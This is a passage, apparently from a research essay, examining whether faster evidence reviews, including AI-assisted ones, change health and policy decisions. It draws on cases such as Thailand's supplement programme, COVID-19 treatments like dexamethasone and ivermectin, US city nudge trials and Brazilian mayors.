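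By then, officials had agreed on iodine, iron and folic acid but not on the doses or whether to combine them in one tablet. Researchers at HITAP, a semi-independent agency under the ministry, quickly reviewed trials, guidelines and earlier reviews. They also surveyed members of the national college of obstetricians. They recommended a combined tablet for most women and iodine alone for those with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. The state drug manufacturer was to produce both, and the programme began nationwide on 1 October 2010.

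The rapid review therefore helped to settle which tablets women got, but officials had decided long before to give them iodine, based on the assessment of the salt programme. Tonmukayakul and colleagues say this plainly, although they worked at HITAP and had reason to emphasise their own influence.

An earlier review might still have helped many women, even though the policy would have been the same. Nearly seven months passed between the ministry's announcement and the start of the programme, and officials spent much of that time arguing about the preparation. If they had received a good review of doses and formulations in March, they might have started months sooner.

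### What the shortcuts cost in accuracy

Tricco and colleagues found only four studies that compared rapid reviews with fuller ones. One compared eight rapid reviews on four topics with systematic reviews and found no substantial differences in conclusions. Another found that one of six rapid assessments reached a different conclusion from its final, peer-reviewed version. In a third, two rapid reviews agreed with later systematic reviews.

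The fourth study found that a rapid review had concluded that potato peel was an effective dressing for burns, while a systematic review by another group had concluded that it was not. Both teams had searched the literature up to the same date, so newer trials cannot explain the difference.

In total, two of 17 rapid reviews (12 per cent) disagreed with the fuller version. The 17 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 36 per cent with so few reviews. Some review teams may also have started from the rapid review when they wrote the full one, which would make agreement more likely. A full review can also be wrong, since human screeners miss eligible studies too.

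How much accuracy a review loses depends on which steps the team cuts. According to Haby and colleagues, searching fewer databases often does little harm, especially if the team also checks reference lists and asks experts. A single person screening the results can miss up to 9 per cent of eligible randomised trials. Haby and colleagues advise against skipping the assessment of study quality. Of the rapid reviews that Tricco and colleagues examined, 7 per cent skipped this step and about half excluded studies because of their language.

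AI could make some of these shortcuts unnecessary. A language model can act as a second screener or read a paper in Portuguese at little extra cost. A service that already delivers reviews in time might therefore gain more from using AI to do the steps it now skips than from delivering sooner.

Decision-makers say they would accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a faster review. In *Trading certainty for speed*, Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017) gave 325 guideline developers and health decision-makers a hypothetical choice between a systematic review that took 18 months and a rapid one that took three. They told respondents to assume that the systematic review would always be right. The median respondent would accept a 10 per cent risk of a wrong answer from the rapid review. For a question about drugs to prevent heart disease, the median was 6.5 per cent. Individual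 answers ranged from zero to 50 per cent.

The existing comparisons cannot show whether rapid reviews meet the 10 per cent limit. The protocol *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews* uses that limit to test one shortcut, a less thorough search. By its calculation, the test needs at least 60 Cochrane reviews.

The limit itself may be too strict where the alternative is to decide without evidence. Consider again the ministry whose programme has a 70 per cent chance of saving 100 lives and a 30 per cent chance of causing 50 deaths. Without a review, it goes ahead and can expect to save 55 lives. Suppose that a rapid review gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the programme is good or bad, and that the ministry follows it. The expected number of lives saved is then:

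70 × (1 − *e*) − 15 × *e* = 70 − 85*e*

With a 10 per cent risk of error, the ministry can expect to save 61.5 lives, 6.5 more than without the review. The review is worth following if the risk is below about 18 per cent. The ministry should tolerate less error for a programme that is more likely to be good, because a wrong review would more often stop something useful.

### What knowledge brokers add to speed

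Many rapid review services employ knowledge brokers, who work with both officials and reviewers. At Evidence Check, a broker helps the policy team write a proposal that sets out the decision it faces, the questions it wants answered and the scope of the review. Moore and colleagues think this may partly explain why agencies used so many of the reviews.

In *Paper 1*, Mijumbi-Deve, Kawooya and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 researchers and policymakers about new rapid review centres in Lebanon, Ethiopia and South Africa. The South African team planned to finish its first review in two weeks, but parts of the official's question were missing or unclear, so the team had to go back to him. A policymaker there said it took time to clarify the question and was glad that the team had brought in an expert to help. The researchers also struggled to turn practical questions about running a service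 into ones that a review could answer.

Two weeks spent clarifying the question adds little to a review that takes a year, but it would be most of the wait if AI cut the rest of the work to two days. A chatbot could ask some of the clarifying questions, but the official would still have to find time to answer them.

The evidence that brokers improve decisions is as limited as the evidence that speed does. *Does knowledge brokering improve the quality of rapid review proposals?* compared proposals before and after a broker worked on them. The Sax Institute reports that the proposals improved and that reviewers became more confident they could meet the policymakers' needs. The study did not measure what agencies did with the finished reviews. Haby and colleagues found no evidence that brokers made officials more likely to use research, though again few studies had tested this.

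Brokers may also help by building trust. The ministry asked HITAP for help outside the agency's usual topic selection process because the two had worked together for years, and through that contact the researchers also learned which questions officials were struggling to answer. Such relationships depend on particular people, and both researchers and policymakers told Mijumbi-Deve and colleagues that ministry staff changed jobs often. In Ethiopia, the official helping to draft the centre's terms of reference left the ministry before the next meeting.

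Faster reviews can reduce this problem. If a fifth of officials change jobs each year, the person who requested a review would have left before it arrived in 28 per cent of cases when the review took 18 months, 6 per cent when it took 15 weeks, and less than 1 per cent when it took a week. But speed would not help the service win the trust of the next official, who may never have heard of it.

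## Rapid evidence and decisions during COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, reviewers cut the time for many reviews from a year or more to weeks or even days. This is the closest thing yet to a large test of whether faster evidence changes decisions, but it is a rough one, because governments also had more reason than usual to ask for evidence and more power to act on it. Where fast evidence did change a decision, the emergency may have contributed as much as the speed.

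### Reviews in days or weeks

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which later measured what machine-learning tools saved, started a rapid review team on 20 March 2020. The team had two or three researchers and an information specialist. All were experienced reviewers, but none specialised in epidemics. Fretheim and colleagues report that one person screened the search results instead of two, and that the team used no formal checklists or meta-analysis. The evidence changed quickly. The team's first review of how age and other illnesses affect the severity of COVID-19 found three studies with a suitable analysis, and an update three weeks later found 12.

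The table compares this team's first month with the Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre and a Canadian service described in *Methods to support evidence-informed decision-making in the midst of COVID-19*.

| Service | Period | Output | Usual time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | March to April 2020 | 8 reviews | 1 to 3 days |
| Canada | May 2020 to July 2021 | More than 31 questions answered, 32 updates | About 2 weeks |
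| Wales | March 2021 to March 2023 | 51 reports | 1 week to 3 months |

The Canadian service counted downloads but had not yet evaluated its effect on decisions. The Welsh centre did try to trace what happened to its reports. *Knowledge mobilisation of rapid evidence reviews to inform health and social care* (Gal, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the centre received 223 questions and accepted 58, choosing those where an answer had a clear route into a decision. Even with this selection, Welsh Government documents cited only 21 of the 51 reports.

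Some reports may have been useful without being cited, and a citation doesn't prove that a report changed anything. One respondent to the centre's survey said that some of the evidence they received mirrored many initiatives already under way in Wales. Gal and colleagues, most of whom worked for the centre or its partners, write that showing actual impact was "challenging and often not possible".

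In their clearest example, the centre took one week to summarise the evidence on the safety of machines that disinfect classrooms with ozone. Officials used the summary to advise ministers, and it influenced the government's decision to use carbon dioxide monitors in schools instead. Speed probably mattered here, since a full rapid review would have taken one to three months.

But the centre offered staff time and close contact with government as well as speed. A member of the government's scientific advisory team worked closely with it. *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders* explains that each review had the equivalent of two full-time researchers, and that the people who asked the question had to attend about three meetings. If they couldn't commit to that, the centre turned the question down. The best evidence that reviews were used came from questions that government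 advisers had asked to inform a specific plan. *Informing evidence-based policy during the COVID-19 pandemic and recovery period* (Cooper, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) also describes fortnightly briefings where officials discussed what to do with the findings.

### Dexamethasone

The fastest change in treatment followed a trial, not a review. RECOVERY, a British platform trial, tested several possible treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol. By 8 June, 175 hospitals had enrolled 11,303 patients, and the organisers stopped recruiting patients to test dexamethasone, a cheap steroid.

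The RECOVERY trial randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or with 6 mg of dexamethasone a day for up to ten days. The final report, *Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19* (2020), found that 22.9 per cent of the 2,104 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 per cent of the 4,321 on usual care alone. The benefit depended on how ill the patients were. The first announcement, the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020), reported that the drug cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those on oxygen alone. Treating about 8 ventilated patients, or about 25 on oxygen alone, would prevent one death. Among patients who needed neither, the RECOVERY Collaborative Group found slightly more deaths with the drug, but the difference could be due to chance.

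Oxford announced the result on 16 June, and British guidelines changed the same day. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, tracked steroid use in 237 British hospitals. Before the announcement, doctors gave steroids to about 29 per cent of patients on oxygen. The share rose to about 49 per cent immediately afterwards and reached 75 to 80 per cent by January 2021. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks took years to spread that far. The odds of getting a steroid were about half as high for patients over 80 as for patients under 50, even after Närhi and colleagues adjusted for severity and other illnesses, though doctors may have had good reasons in some cases.

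Synthesis contributed little to this jump. The reviews available in early 2020 mostly pointed against using steroids. *Current evidence for directed and supportive investigational therapies against COVID-19* recounts that WHO advised against routine steroids, largely because of experience with influenza and with MERS, a related coronavirus. A Cochrane review had found more deaths among influenza patients on steroids, but it rested on observational studies, in which the sickest patients may have been the most likely to get the drug. A faster synthesis in March 2020 would probably have given doctors the wrong advice sooner.

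More studies of the same kind would not have helped much either. Wüstner, Hogger and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients*, found 106 studies of steroids for COVID-19 from the first year of the pandemic, 96 of them observational. Randomised trials included only 9 per cent of the patients in these studies, but 57 per cent of the patients in the studies that guidelines from WHO, Germany and the United States drew on. RECOVERY had almost four times as many patients as all the other randomised steroid trials together.

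A meta-analysis of trials in critically ill patients appeared on 2 September, 11 weeks after the announcement of the RECOVERY trial's dexamethasone results, and found that steroids lowered the odds of death by about a third. WHO and NICE published recommendations the next day. This synthesis may well have mattered in countries that waited for WHO, but British doctors had started to change their practice in June.

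In *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, Knowlson and Torgerson (2020) estimated that announcing the result early, instead of waiting for the journal article on 17 July, saved 260 lives in Britain in the first month. This assumes that no patients would have had steroids without the announcement and that all eligible patients got them afterwards. If use rose by only 20 percentage points, the increase that Närhi and colleagues measured, the announcement saved closer to 50 lives.

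Recruitment was the bottleneck, and speeding it up could have saved many more lives than announcing the result early. RECOVERY enrolled about 15 per cent of eligible patients, and the share at individual hospitals ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that if the trial had enrolled 50 per cent, the result could have come out on 9 April and 2,880 fewer patients would have died by mid-July. With the same correction for actual use, the estimate falls to nearly 600, still more than ten times the gain from an earlier announcement.

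Several things probably made doctors change so quickly. The trial was large and measured deaths, and many doctors had taken part in it. The drug was already in hospital pharmacies, and a single health service could tell all its hospitals what to do. Mahase reported in *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news article, that hospitals would hear within 24 hours. One case can't show which of these mattered most, but the use of another cheap, easily available drug spread quickly without good evidence.

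### Hydroxychloroquine

In March 2020, a French team reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the coronavirus from patients faster. The analysis covered 36 patients, and the team had not randomly assigned them to treatment. It also left out six treated patients, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died.

On 28 March, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients who could not join a trial. Knowlson and Torgerson say it did so on little robust evidence. On 5 June, the RECOVERY team announced that the drug did not reduce deaths. In the final results, 27.0 per cent of patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0 per cent on usual care. The FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it.

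In March the FDA already knew that nobody had shown whether the drug worked, so a faster review could only have confirmed this. An emergency authorisation can still be reasonable if the drug is fairly safe and the regulator can withdraw permission later, but any early approval makes it harder to recruit for trials. Britain's chief medical officers instead asked doctors in April not to use unproven treatments outside trials, which helped the RECOVERY trial produce a result on hydroxychloroquine in under three months.

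Hydroxychloroquine also shows what can happen when decision-makers act quickly on unverified evidence. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published an analysis of the purported records of 96,000 patients, which linked the drug to more deaths. Three days later, WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own international trial. Outside researchers soon questioned the records, and the company that supplied them would not let independent auditors see the full data. WHO resumed that part of the trial on 3 June, and the journal retracted the paper the next day. The pause lasted only about nine days because critics responded almost as quickly as WHO had.

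Wüstner and colleagues counted 115 studies of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine in hospital patients by February 2021, of which 13 were randomised. They attribute the early use of such drugs partly to political pressure and hype.

### Ivermectin and the pooling of unreliable trials

Evidence synthesis itself misled people about ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites. Bryant and colleagues (2021), in the *American Journal of Therapeutics*, pooled 15 trials with 2,438 patients and estimated that the drug reduced deaths by 62 per cent (relative risk 0.38, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.73). One of the most influential trials was Egyptian, and its researchers had posted it online in November 2020 without peer review. They reported 2 deaths among 200 patients on ivermectin and 24 among 200 on a comparison treatment.

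Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, examined the trial's patient data and found records that seemed to be duplicates and patients who had apparently died before the trial began. The website that hosted the paper withdrew it in July 2021. Without this trial, Bryant and colleagues' estimate became a 49 per cent reduction (relative risk 0.51, interval 0.27 to 0.95), which still looked like a large and statistically significant benefit.

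The benefit disappeared only when researchers examined the other trials as well. Hill and colleagues had published a meta-analysis that included the Egyptian trial and found 56 per cent fewer deaths with ivermectin. They retracted it and, in a new analysis in 2022, sorted the trials by quality. Across all the trials, ivermectin still appeared to halve deaths. When they excluded trials with signs of fraud or a high risk of bias, the reduction was about 10 per cent and could easily have been due to chance. In a large Brazilian trial published that year, 14.7 per cent of patients on ivermectin needed hospital care or a long stay in an emergency department, compared with 16.3 per cent on a placebo, but the difference was not significant.

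Small trials of magnesium had similarly misled reviewers, but probably because of chance and selective publication. Invented or corrupted data are harder to notice, because meta-analysts usually work from the totals in a published paper, which can look sound even when the trial is bad. Lawrence and colleagues therefore argued in *Nature Medicine* that reviewers should ask for the data on each patient. An AI system that extracted every published number correctly would have repeated the mistake with ivermectin, but one that had the patient data could have searched them for duplicates within minutes.

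Faster evidence synthesis gives a faulty trial more time to do harm before anyone exposes it. The Egyptian ivermectin trial was public for about eight months before its withdrawal. A review that began the day the trial appeared and took the usual 67 weeks would still have been in progress at the withdrawal and could have dropped it. A review that took two days would have spread the wrong answer for nearly all of those eight months. Faster synthesis also makes the estimate easier to correct, but the correction has to reach the people who acted on the first version. US pharmacies filled about 88,000 ivermectin prescriptions in one week of August 2021, a month after the withdrawal, compared with about 3,600 per week before the pandemic.

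### Duplicate and outdated reviews

Several early meta-analyses of ivermectin included the same Egyptian trial. Because they had mostly pooled the same evidence, their agreement was weaker confirmation than a doctor might have assumed. Two teams that review a question independently can catch each other's mistakes in searching or extracting data, but not a fault in a trial they both trust.

Duplicate reviews were common during the pandemic. McDonald, Turner and colleagues examined the published systematic reviews of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, and concluded in 2022 that most were redundant and out of date. The New Republic reports that even accelerated reviews early in the pandemic were often outdated when they came out. The Welsh centre tried to avoid duplication by checking for existing reviews first and publishing a list of the questions it was working on. If AI makes reviews take almost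 no effort, people will have less reason to check whether one already exists.

Quality suffered too, in both the reviews and the studies they covered. In most of the Welsh reviews, one person selected the studies, sometimes with a second person checking a sample. A randomised trial cited in *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders* found that a single person screening abstracts missed 13 per cent of relevant studies on average, while two people missed 3 per cent. In a minority of the centre's early reports, the reviewers did not clearly state which shortcuts they had taken. The Norwegian review team was so frustrated by small, simple studies of risk factors that it asked journals to stop publishing them.

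### Schools, masks and lockdowns

In Norway, the evidence came too late for one decision about schools, and for another, advice came in time but was not followed. In Springer Nature Communities' *From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT*, staff at the public health institute recall that the authorities needed to know within a week whether to close schools. The first decision came much faster. At 7.45 in the morning on 12 March 2020, the health minister and the head of the Directorate of Health agreed on measures that included closing schools. Camilla Stoltenberg, who ran the institute, missed the meeting and heard the news in a taxi on the way to the announcement, according to The Local's *'Closing schools may made virus spread faster'* (2020). The closures went against the institute's recommendations.

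The country had reported its first case only 15 days earlier, and the institute's rapid review team did not yet exist. To be ready for that meeting, a one-week review would have had to start by 5 March, before anyone knew the meeting would take place. Only a review prepared in advance, perhaps from studies of influenza, could have been ready in time.

The order from the Norwegian Directorate of Health (2020) ran for two weeks, so the government soon had to decide again. On 23 March, the institute proposed that the government consider reopening kindergartens and schools for children up to age ten. Prime Minister Erna Solberg overruled this the next day and kept schools closed until after Easter, as The Local's *Norway extends lockdown until after Easter* (2020) reports from leaked documents.

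Faster synthesis would probably not have changed the second decision. *Infection prevention guidelines and considerations for paediatric risk groups*, which describes how Norway later reopened its primary schools, says that the evidence that closures reduced transmission was limited, while their harms were evident. With so little known, it was reasonable for the institute to conclude that the harm to children was too great and for the government to decide not to risk more infections. Better studies might have narrowed the disagreement. By 1 April, 185 countries had closed schools in all or part of their territory, but hardly any had done so in a way that let researchers measure the effect. That year, Fretheim and several colleagues called for randomised trials of school closures.

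Officials received evidence on masks in time to use it, but its implications depended on how many people were infected. In June 2020, a rapid review by the Norwegian institute estimated that 200,000 people without symptoms would have to wear masks for a week to prevent one infection. The authorities did not recommend masks for the general public. In August, as cases rose, they began recommending masks on crowded public transport in Oslo. The change did not require new evidence about masks, because masks prevent more infections when more people are infected. If infections become 50 times as common and masks work equally well, only 4,000 people have to wear one for a week to prevent an infection.

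Governments with the same advice also acted at different times. On 21 September 2020, SAGE, the group of scientists that advised the British government in emergencies, listed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider immediately. Wales began a 17-day lockdown on 23 October, and England began a four-week one on 5 November. Ministers in both countries had received the advice weeks before they acted, and spent the time weighing it against the harm a lockdown would do to jobs, schooling and other health care.

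## What makes organisations act on evidence

City governments have far fewer reasons to hesitate over rewording a letter than ministers had over imposing a lockdown. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran randomised trials of changes to the letters, emails and texts they sent to residents. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) reports which of these changes the cities later adopted.

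### Thirty cities that tested their own letters

The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that also ran the British comparison of reviews written with and without AI. It specialises in nudges, which are small changes to how an organisation presents a choice or request. In one trial, a city sent some people with overdue traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid within three months. In other trials, cities encouraged people to get a free medical check-up or attend a police entrance exam. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent.

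Few organisations will have evidence that is easier to act on. The changes were cheap, and the city had tested them on its own residents. Any legal or political objections had come up before the trial began. The staff who would have to adopt a change had helped design it, and received a short report and a presentation of the results. Some still remembered the results years later, correctly in 14 of 15 cases.

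From March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year contacting the 67 departments involved and got an answer about every trial. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used it at any time after the trial, even if it had since stopped. By that measure, the cities adopted nudges from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent.

Before the results were public, 118 people, mostly researchers, predicted them in a survey. The table compares their average predictions with the counts that DellaVigna and colleagues report.

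| Trials | Number adopted | Share adopted (per cent) | Predicted share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative result | 4 of 16 | 25 | 11 |
| Positive result, not significant | 6 of 24 | 25 | 23 |
| Positive and significant result | 10 of 33 | 30 | 47 |
| New communication | 6 of 52 | 12 | 30 |
| Communication the city already sent | 14 of 21 | 67 | 41 |

Cities were hardly more likely to adopt nudges that had clearly worked than nudges that had failed. They may have kept some of the failures because the new wording was clearer. The size of the effect mattered a little more, with cities adopting 17 per cent of the nudges in the bottom third by effect and 38 per cent of those in the top third, but this difference could be due to chance. So could the differences between large and small cities, and between departments that had kept the staff who worked on the trial and those that had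 lost them.

Cities adopted the nudge 67 per cent of the time when they had already been sending the letter or email before the trial, and 12 per cent of the time when the trial had introduced a new communication. This difference was by far the best predictor of adoption. The forecasters expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. Government workers' forecasts were closer than researchers', but they still expected a gap of only 22 points.

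The weak overall response to evidence combines two very different groups. Cities that already sent the communication seem to have followed the evidence quite well, adopting 9 of the 10 nudges with a significant positive result and 5 of the 11 others, although with only 21 trials that pattern is uncertain. Where the communication was new, cities adopted just 1 of the 23 nudges with a significant positive result and 5 of the 29 others. The nudges they dropped included two that had raised the outcome by more than 20 points.

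In the earlier chain of probabilities, raising the chance that an organisation acts from 0.3 to 0.9 changed more decisions than making nearly every review timely. Those values happen to match the adoption rates for significant results here, which were 30 per cent overall and 90 per cent where the city already sent the letter.

### Inertia, cost and capacity

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia, the tendency of organisations to keep doing what they already do. If a city sends a letter about business taxes every year, somebody already has the job of sending it, and changing the text takes little effort. But if the city sent the letter only for a trial, nobody has the job of sending it again once the trial ends.

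The cities' behaviour fits this account. When they didn't adopt a nudge in a new communication, it was because they sent nothing afterwards, not because they preferred other wording. In six trials that tested several versions, the city adopted one of them, and in five of those trials it chose the most effective.

The gap was almost the same for emails and texts, which cost practically nothing to send, so it is unlikely to arise because cities have a budget for existing letters but not for new ones. It also seems unlikely to arise because better-run cities both send more letters and make better use of evidence, since the gap was just as large within the ten cities that had run trials of both existing and new communications. It was still 60 points after DellaVigna and colleagues allowed for the policy area, the effect of the nudge, the seniority of the staff and several other differences.

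Differences between departments in the same city are harder to rule out. Departments that already sent the communication were somewhat more likely to put forms online, so they may have been better at communicating. Existing and new letters were also not assigned at random. Inertia is a broad label, too, and overlaps with capacity. An email is free to send, but somebody has to compile the list of recipients every month, and a busy department might sensibly decide against it.

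DellaVigna and colleagues asked city staff what would have helped their cities adopt successful nudges. Staff answered for 25 of the 31 trials in which a nudge had worked but the city had not adopted it, and 45 officials elsewhere also responded. Of seven kinds of help, both groups rated priority from senior decision-makers highest, followed by logistical support, training, extra staff and money, with stronger evidence and reminders last. One respondent said that if evaluation isn't part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list". People may find it more comfortable to blame their bosses than themselves, but the low rating for stronger evidence is consistent with what the cities did.

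Averaged over all the trials, the nudges that cities adopted improved outcomes by 0.89 percentage points, about a third of the 2.70 points possible if they had adopted every nudge with a positive effect. Cities achieved 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points with communications they already sent, but only 0.32 of 2.48 with new ones. All these figures are probably somewhat high, because they use the best-performing version in each trial, and some versions do well by luck.

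They also allow a rough comparison between the benefits of faster results and wider adoption. Suppose cities use each nudge they adopt for five years. Getting results a year sooner would give them one more year of the 0.89-point improvement. Adopting every effective nudge would add 1.81 points in each of the five years, for a total gain about ten times as large.

The 27 per cent figure leaves out some uses of the evidence. In 22 per cent of cases, staff said a trial had led the city to try similar wording elsewhere or to run more trials of its own. These wider uses were more common after significant results, and whether the original letter was new made no clear difference. The 22 per cent figure depends on what staff chose to mention, but it suggests that a city can learn from a trial even when it drops the letter.

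There are some signs of the same pattern outside nudges, which are unusually small policies and so might not be representative. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kremer and colleagues of development projects funded by the US government. Projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one. Using an existing network may also have been cheaper, which would explain part of the difference.

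Companies can be slow to adopt as well, even when they stand to profit. Researchers showed Pakistani football manufacturers a more efficient production method, and 14 per cent took it up. DellaVigna and colleagues expect similar bottlenecks even in companies that constantly run experiments online, unless software automatically switches to the winning version. An AI company that already reviews every model before release should find it easier to act on a new safety finding than one that would have to set up a review. This is an inference by analogy from evidence about letters on fines and taxes.

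### Brazilian mayors and the tax reminder

The US cities already had the evidence, but many leaders have never seen the research on a policy. An experiment in Brazil shows that telling them about it can be enough to change what some of them do. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities that held a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on how to increase local tax revenue.

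The presenter explained that several randomised trials had tested letters reminding people to pay their taxes. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10 per cent, and one noting that most people pay on time raised it by 20 per cent. Mayors saw a template for the letter and took home a printed policy brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each municipality whether it sent reminders.

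Mayors were invited at random to a session on research, and 37.9 per cent of those invited attended. Mayors who choose to attend may differ from those who don't, so Hjort and colleagues estimated the effect of attending from the random invitation, which was the only systematic difference between the invited mayors and the control group. Attending raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points, from 32 per cent in the control group.

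If the municipalities of the mayors who attended would otherwise have sent reminders at the same rate as the control group, about 42 per cent of them sent reminders and 58 per cent did not, even though the policy was cheap and uncontroversial. On that assumption, the session changed the decision in about one in seven of the municipalities that would not otherwise have sent reminders. For every 100 mayors invited, including those who stayed away, about four more municipalities sent reminders.

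The session may have worked partly by means other than the trial results. The experiment cannot rule out that a plain recommendation from respected universities would have done as well, and the template probably helped by reducing the work of setting up a new letter. A reminder that tax collection matters is a less likely explanation, because it should also have led mayors to adopt other measures, and the session did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying on time.

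Brazilian mayors have considerable personal power over local policy, so the session put the evidence in front of the person who could make it a priority, which is what the US staff said they most needed. The timing was also good because the mayors were about to begin a four-year term. But they had not been waiting for anyone to finish a review. One of the trials dated from 1996, and nobody had brought them the results. AI could write a tailored brief for each of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities at little cost, but the briefs would still have to compete for the mayors' attention, and most of the mayors invited to the session did not come.

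DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data to see whether the session had more effect in places that already sent a letter. In one version of their model, the session was more than ten times as persuasive there. But that result depends on how they define adoption, and another model fits the data just as well, so the reanalysis adds little to the case for inertia.

### How officials change their minds

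Somebody in an organisation has to believe a finding before the organisation can act on it. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 Brazilian officials trade chances of winning a trip for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. The officials gave up chances worth about $36 on average. Most of those who learned the results moved their own estimates towards them, and further for large studies than for small ones. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

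How far a person should move depends on how certain they were before and how precise the new result is. Under Bayes' rule, the share of the distance they should move towards the new result is

*k* = (prior variance) / (prior variance + variance of the new result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study then finds a rise of 5 points. If the study's standard error is also 1, the weight given to the study, *k*, is 0.5 and the official's new estimate should be 4. If the standard error is 3, *k* is 0.1 and the estimate should rise only to 3.2.

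Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how closely people follow this rule. They surveyed 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw invented results, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected, and whether the confidence intervals were narrow, wide or missing.

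People changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than if they had started with the same beliefs and followed Bayes' rule. They would also be too sure of that estimate, with a 95 per cent interval 31 per cent too narrow. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But researchers showed much the same biases when they saw new results.

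Hjort and colleagues, however, looked for the bias towards good news among the Brazilian officials and did not find it. Neglect of uncertainty is more worrying for fast synthesis, because an early review often has only a few small trials to pool. The early magnesium trials, for example, suggested a very large benefit from little evidence, and people in these experiments would take that kind of result too seriously.

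Changing the format of evidence can reduce the problem. Vivalt and Coville found that people came closer to Bayes' rule when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested two other aids. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 employees of 22 US federal agencies took part in 2021. Their valuations of programmes rose by only 0.33 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in impact. At that rate, a programme with twice the impact gets a valuation about 26 per cent higher.

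One aid showed programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of their impact into a single measure. With these aids, the response of valuations to impact rose from 0.33 to 0.53, so doubling the impact would raise the valuation by about 44 per cent. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that experience with evaluation did not make people more sensitive to impact. This suggests that the task itself is difficult and that training alone may not solve the problem. AI could add comparisons like these to every review, which might help some decisions more than delivering the review a month sooner, although neither experiment tracked the officials' real budget decisions.

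### What officials look for in a study

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) surveyed 1,713 employees of US cities and counties in November 2025. It showed them pairs of invented programmes, each with a table of randomly varied facts about the programme and its evaluation, and asked which programme, if either, they would recommend.

| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
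|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised trial instead of focus groups | 2.2 (could be chance) |

Officials found a large effect about equally impressive whether it came from a randomised trial or from focus groups. They even judged a study more reliable when its effect was large. Presenting a large effect as a percentage change, which usually produces a bigger number, raised the chance of a recommendation by more than 10 points compared with some other ways of stating it. If officials react like this in their jobs, they will not allow for weak studies in a hurried review, so the reviewers have to. Only 0.7 per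 cent of those invited took part, so the participants may be unusually interested in research.

These stated preferences are almost the reverse of what the 30 cities did. The size of the effect mattered about five times as much as existing processes in the stated preferences, but it made only a modest difference to adoption in the cities, where an existing letter made a difference of 55 points. The two studies measure different things, since recommending a programme is only the first step towards running it. But the contrast is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask officials what would make them use evidence. Like the forecasters, officials seem to underestimate how much depends on who has to do the work afterwards.

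Officials also care about where evidence comes from. In an experiment reported in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers accepted a programme whose effect on school enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. Most programmes' entire effect is smaller than that. Policymakers accepted a similar reduction, 6.4 points, for evidence from their own country. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials prefer large studies and studies from places like their own, but have no preference for experiments over observational studies. A systematic review that pools trials from around the world may therefore persuade an official less than one local study, however quickly the review arrives.

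Involving officials in the research may make them more likely to act on it. A 2024 study by Bonargent found that projects researchers developed with policymakers were up to 20 percentage points more likely to lead to policy change. Some of that difference may come from the choice of partners, because a government that agrees to help with a study is probably more willing to act on it. The US cities also designed their trials with researchers, but did not use most of the results.

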